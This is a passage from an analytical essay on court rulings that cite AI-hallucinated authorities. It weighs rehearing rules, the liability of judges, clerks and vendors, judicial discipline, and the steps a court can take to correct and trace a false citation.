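The best argument for the stricter rule is that a losing party is entitled to the judge's own reasons, based on real law. If an appeal court supplies better reasons, the party never had a chance to argue against them before the trial judge. A false citation is also evidence of carelessness, and a judge who didn't check one authority may not have checked the rest.

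The main drawback of the "iota" rule is the extra work it creates. Suppose 100 orders contain a false authority and 20 of them reach the wrong result. Under the "iota" rule, courts rehear all 100. Under the Andhra Pradesh test, appeal judges review all 100 on the merits. If they recognise three-quarters of the wrong results, they send 15 orders back for rehearing and leave five wrong ones in place. If a review takes a fifth as much work as a rehearing, the reviews and the 15 rehearings together take as much work as 35 rehearings. The "iota" rule therefore takes the work of 13 more rehearings for each additional wrong result it corrects, assuming that the rehearings get everything right. A court might reasonably accept that extra work when someone could go to prison, but not in a dispute over a month's rent.

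Delay also affects some parties more than others. The Supreme Court didn't decide who should win the insolvency case, but it asked the tribunal to rule within about two weeks, which would limit further delay. The CorMedix correction took 27 days and changed nothing for the company. A rehearing before the same judge is quick, but that judge has already committed to a result. A new judge would look at the case afresh but need time to learn it.

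The two approaches also give the parties different incentives. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check any ruling against them for hallucinations, because this costs less than an appeal. Under the "iota" rule, a single false citation wins a rehearing, so losing parties will look harder and courts will learn of more errors. Debtors who benefit from delay will look just as hard, even if they have no defence. A party could also plant an invented case in its own brief, hoping the judge will mention it and so give the party grounds for a rehearing if it loses. A court could prevent this by refusing to let parties benefit from false authorities they supplied.

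Under the Andhra Pradesh test, by contrast, a losing party gains nothing by exposing a false citation that made no difference to the result. Fewer people will therefore report these citations, and more of them will remain in judgments for others to copy. Tilhari's ruling identified the four false citations but left the trial judge's order unchanged.

The scope of the "iota" rule is open to argument. All six authorities in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* were false in some way, so the Supreme Court didn't need to decide what effect a single harmless false authority would have. The rule could therefore be a dictum, although Indian courts usually give great weight even to the Supreme Court's dicta. The rule also covers only "fake or hallucinated" material, and it is unclear whether that includes a real ruling cited for something it doesn't say. A lawyer's typing error can also look like a fabrication.

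Calling a ruling "no decision" could also tempt people to ignore it. If the baker's landlord spots a false citation in an order to pay damages, he might conclude that he owes nothing. An order that cites a false authority should still bind the parties until a court sets it aside or suspends it. The Supreme Court's handling of the case supports this safer reading, since it formally set aside the two rulings and ordered the parties to leave things as they were until the tribunal decided again.

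A workable compromise would be to presume that a false authority affected the result. The party defending the order could rebut this by showing that the judge's other written reasons are enough on their own, and the court would then delete the false citation. In the table, the order that cites both *Pell* and *Crane* would stand, while the one that cites only *Crane* would be sent back to the judge. *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia divorce case, is a partial example of this approach, because the trial court's order lost its usual presumption of correctness over two invented cases.

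### Who answers for the error

| Who | Possible fault | What can follow | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Signing without checking, or concealing the error | Appeal, reassignment of the case, discipline | Immunity from damages |
| Clerk or intern | Using AI without permission, or not checking its output | Dismissal, or action by a law school | The judge still signs the ruling |
| Court administration | Buying an untested tool, or ignoring reports of errors | Audits and political oversight | Litigants have few ways to sue |
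| Vendor | Defects, gaps in the collection, unannounced changes | A contract claim by the court | Caps on liability, and no contract with the litigant |

A person who loses a case because of an invented ruling normally can't sue the judge. Common-law countries give judges very broad immunity from damages for their judicial decisions. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court applied it to a judge who had approved, without a hearing, a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The immunity exists because losing parties could otherwise sue after almost every case, and judges might then favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue. American courts have generally extended it to law clerks who help a judge decide cases.

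Judicial immunity doesn't prevent an appeal, which is the losing party's main remedy. An appeal can correct the result, but it doesn't usually compensate the party for the months lost. The party also has to discover the error before the deadline for appealing, because after that most courts reopen judgments only on narrow grounds.

Neals and Wingate wrote that they had taken appropriate action over the conduct of the intern and the clerk, but neither said what that action was. The intern's law school told Neals that the student had also broken the school's rules. Junior staff should answer for breaking a clear rule, but a judge who delegates research also has to make sure someone checks it. Courts already expect this of lawyers. When Colorado suspended a lawyer in *People v. Crabill*, the fact that he had blamed an intern counted against him.

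The Administrative Office of the United States Courts told the Senate that the federal guidance of July 2025 reminds not only judges and staff but also "those who approve the use of AI" that they are accountable for work done with it. This could matter when a court buys a precedent tool centrally, because the officials who buy it are in the best position to find out whether its collection ends before *Pell*. The Administrative Office doesn't describe any consequence for them.

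A vendor's responsibility depends mostly on its contract with the court. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy and limit damages to the fees paid. If Riverside County's $10,000 agreement with Learned Hand had such a cap, the court could recover at most $10,000, which might not cover the cost of a single long rehearing. The baker has no contract with the vendor. To win a negligence claim, the baker would have to overcome the objection that the judge, not the software, made the decision. When an intern uses a public chatbot, the court may have no contract with the vendor either.

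Courts would probably gain more from requiring vendors to report errors than from a right to damages. The vendor may be the only one who can see that its tool gave the same wrong answer in several courts. A contract could require it to preserve the relevant records, tell every affected court within a few days and help find the rulings that relied on the answer. The contract could also require the vendor to give notice before changing the underlying model, and to pay for rechecking rulings if it doesn't.

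### Discipline of judges

None of the judges in these cases is known to have been formally penalised. The US appeal court removed Wingate from the Mississippi case, a step it called extraordinary, but did not sanction him. Tilhari accepted the trial judge's report and her promise to be more careful. In the insolvency case, the Supreme Court set the rulings aside without ordering any discipline for the tribunal members.

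Lawyers have fared worse. In Georgia, the prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI to draft an order denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. The trial judge adopted much of it, including invented citations. The Georgia Supreme Court vacated the ruling in May 2026, Scarcella reports for Reuters. It also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. The court also urged trial judges to keep in mind, when reviewing draft orders, that the lawyer may have used AI.

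Grassley has objected to this difference. In a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he complained that some judges seem to think "accountability runs only one way". He added that a magistrate judge had publicly criticised a lawyer for using AI in a brief, in a case assigned to Neals or Wingate.

The Supreme Court of India has changed how it describes judges' reliance on invented rulings. In February, discussing a trial judge's order, it declared that such reliance is "not an error in the decision making" but misconduct, with legal consequences to follow. In July it called citing unverified AI-generated rulings misconduct by a lawyer, but described a judge's reliance on them as "a serious lapse". It told the Bar Council of India to set up a committee on discipline for lawyers and gave no similar instruction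 about judges. This focus on lawyers is odd, because the bank had sworn that the tribunal found the six authorities itself.

If officials can punish judges for getting the law wrong, they can also punish them for unwelcome decisions. The US federal complaints system therefore allows complaints to be dismissed if they only dispute the merits of a ruling, and only Congress can remove a federal judge. A complaint about a false citation is more likely to succeed if it concerns the judge's conduct, such as hiding the error or refusing to correct it.

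A bill in New York would clarify state judges' responsibility for AI-generated errors. State senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it in November 2026, and the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that she will seek to pass it in the 2027 session. Judges could still use AI, but issuing a court order containing "fabricated legal authority" would be misconduct. The State Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate how far the judge was to blame and whether the fabrication affected the outcome, then decide whether to sanction the judge.

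The bill responds to incidents in other places, namely the Neals and Wingate orders and the fictitious AI-generated citations that an Oklahoma judge admitted issuing. Hinchey believes the law would be the first of its kind in the country. The newspaper describes fabricated authority as statutes or case law that don't exist. Under that definition, the bill would cover the *Cousins* citation but might not cover the known errors in CorMedix, which were invented quotations and misstated outcomes from real cases. The bill would be more useful if it expressly covered such errors.

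Sensible penalties would depend on what the judge did before and after the error. A judge who relied on one false citation, corrected it openly and had reasonable checks in place may need only advice or training. Repeated failures to check deserve a formal reprimand. Concealing the error is more serious than either, because it keeps the parties from seeking a remedy and discourages other judges from admitting their mistakes.

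### What to do after finding a false authority

A judge who learns of a possible false authority in a ruling should immediately tell all the parties, identify the passage and give them a short time to comment. If someone is about to act on the ruling, the judge should also consider suspending it. In *Gummadi Usha Rani*, the Supreme Court halted the use of the disputed report before deciding the appeal. The need for suspension is greater when a ruling sends someone to prison or evicts a tenant, since a later correction may not undo the harm.

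The judge or a clerk who didn't write the draft should then recheck every authority, quotation, party name and reference to the record. Checking only the errors the other side found isn't enough, as the *Cousins* citation shows. A short correction is enough for a misspelt name, but if a false authority supports the reasoning, the judge should withdraw the ruling and let the parties argue the point again.

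Neals and Wingate each removed his original ruling from public view because he feared that people, especially those without lawyers, might rely on it. That concern is reasonable, but removal also hides what went wrong. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that Grassley asked both judges to put the originals back on the docket. The appeal court in Wingate's case called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion. Wingate noted that no policy covered how to mark a corrected opinion. A court could keep the original online with "withdrawn" printed across every page and a link to the new version. The new version should carry its own date and a list of the changes.

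The court should next find out which later filings and judgments cite the withdrawn ruling. Schlegel argues in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that a judge's mistake spreads further than a lawyer's because a ruling sets precedent. Litigants elsewhere can cite even a trial court's ruling as persuasive, as happened with the CorMedix opinion. A clerk should look up the ruling in a citator, then search filings and judgments for its name and case number, because citators may not cover recent briefs. The court should write to the judges in any case that cites the ruling. It should also ask legal databases and the suppliers of precedent tools to mark or remove their copies, because a tool may otherwise keep retrieving it.

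If the false authority came from a shared tool, the court should search other judgments for the invented case name and ask the vendor which other judges received the same answer. It should also recheck a sample of recent drafts by the person who made the mistake, as the Crown Prosecution Service did with its lawyer's other cases.

Finally, the court should publish the cause of the error. Neals and Wingate did so only after a senator wrote to them, about three months after the withdrawals. Their letters name the tools and the missing reviews but leave out the intern's and the clerk's prompts and the tools' output, so other chambers can't tell whether ChatGPT invented the CorMedix quotations or the intern garbled real ones. A one-page notice with the prompt, the output, the version of the tool and the check that failed would settle this without naming junior staff. Other courts could then add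 the prompt to their own tests.
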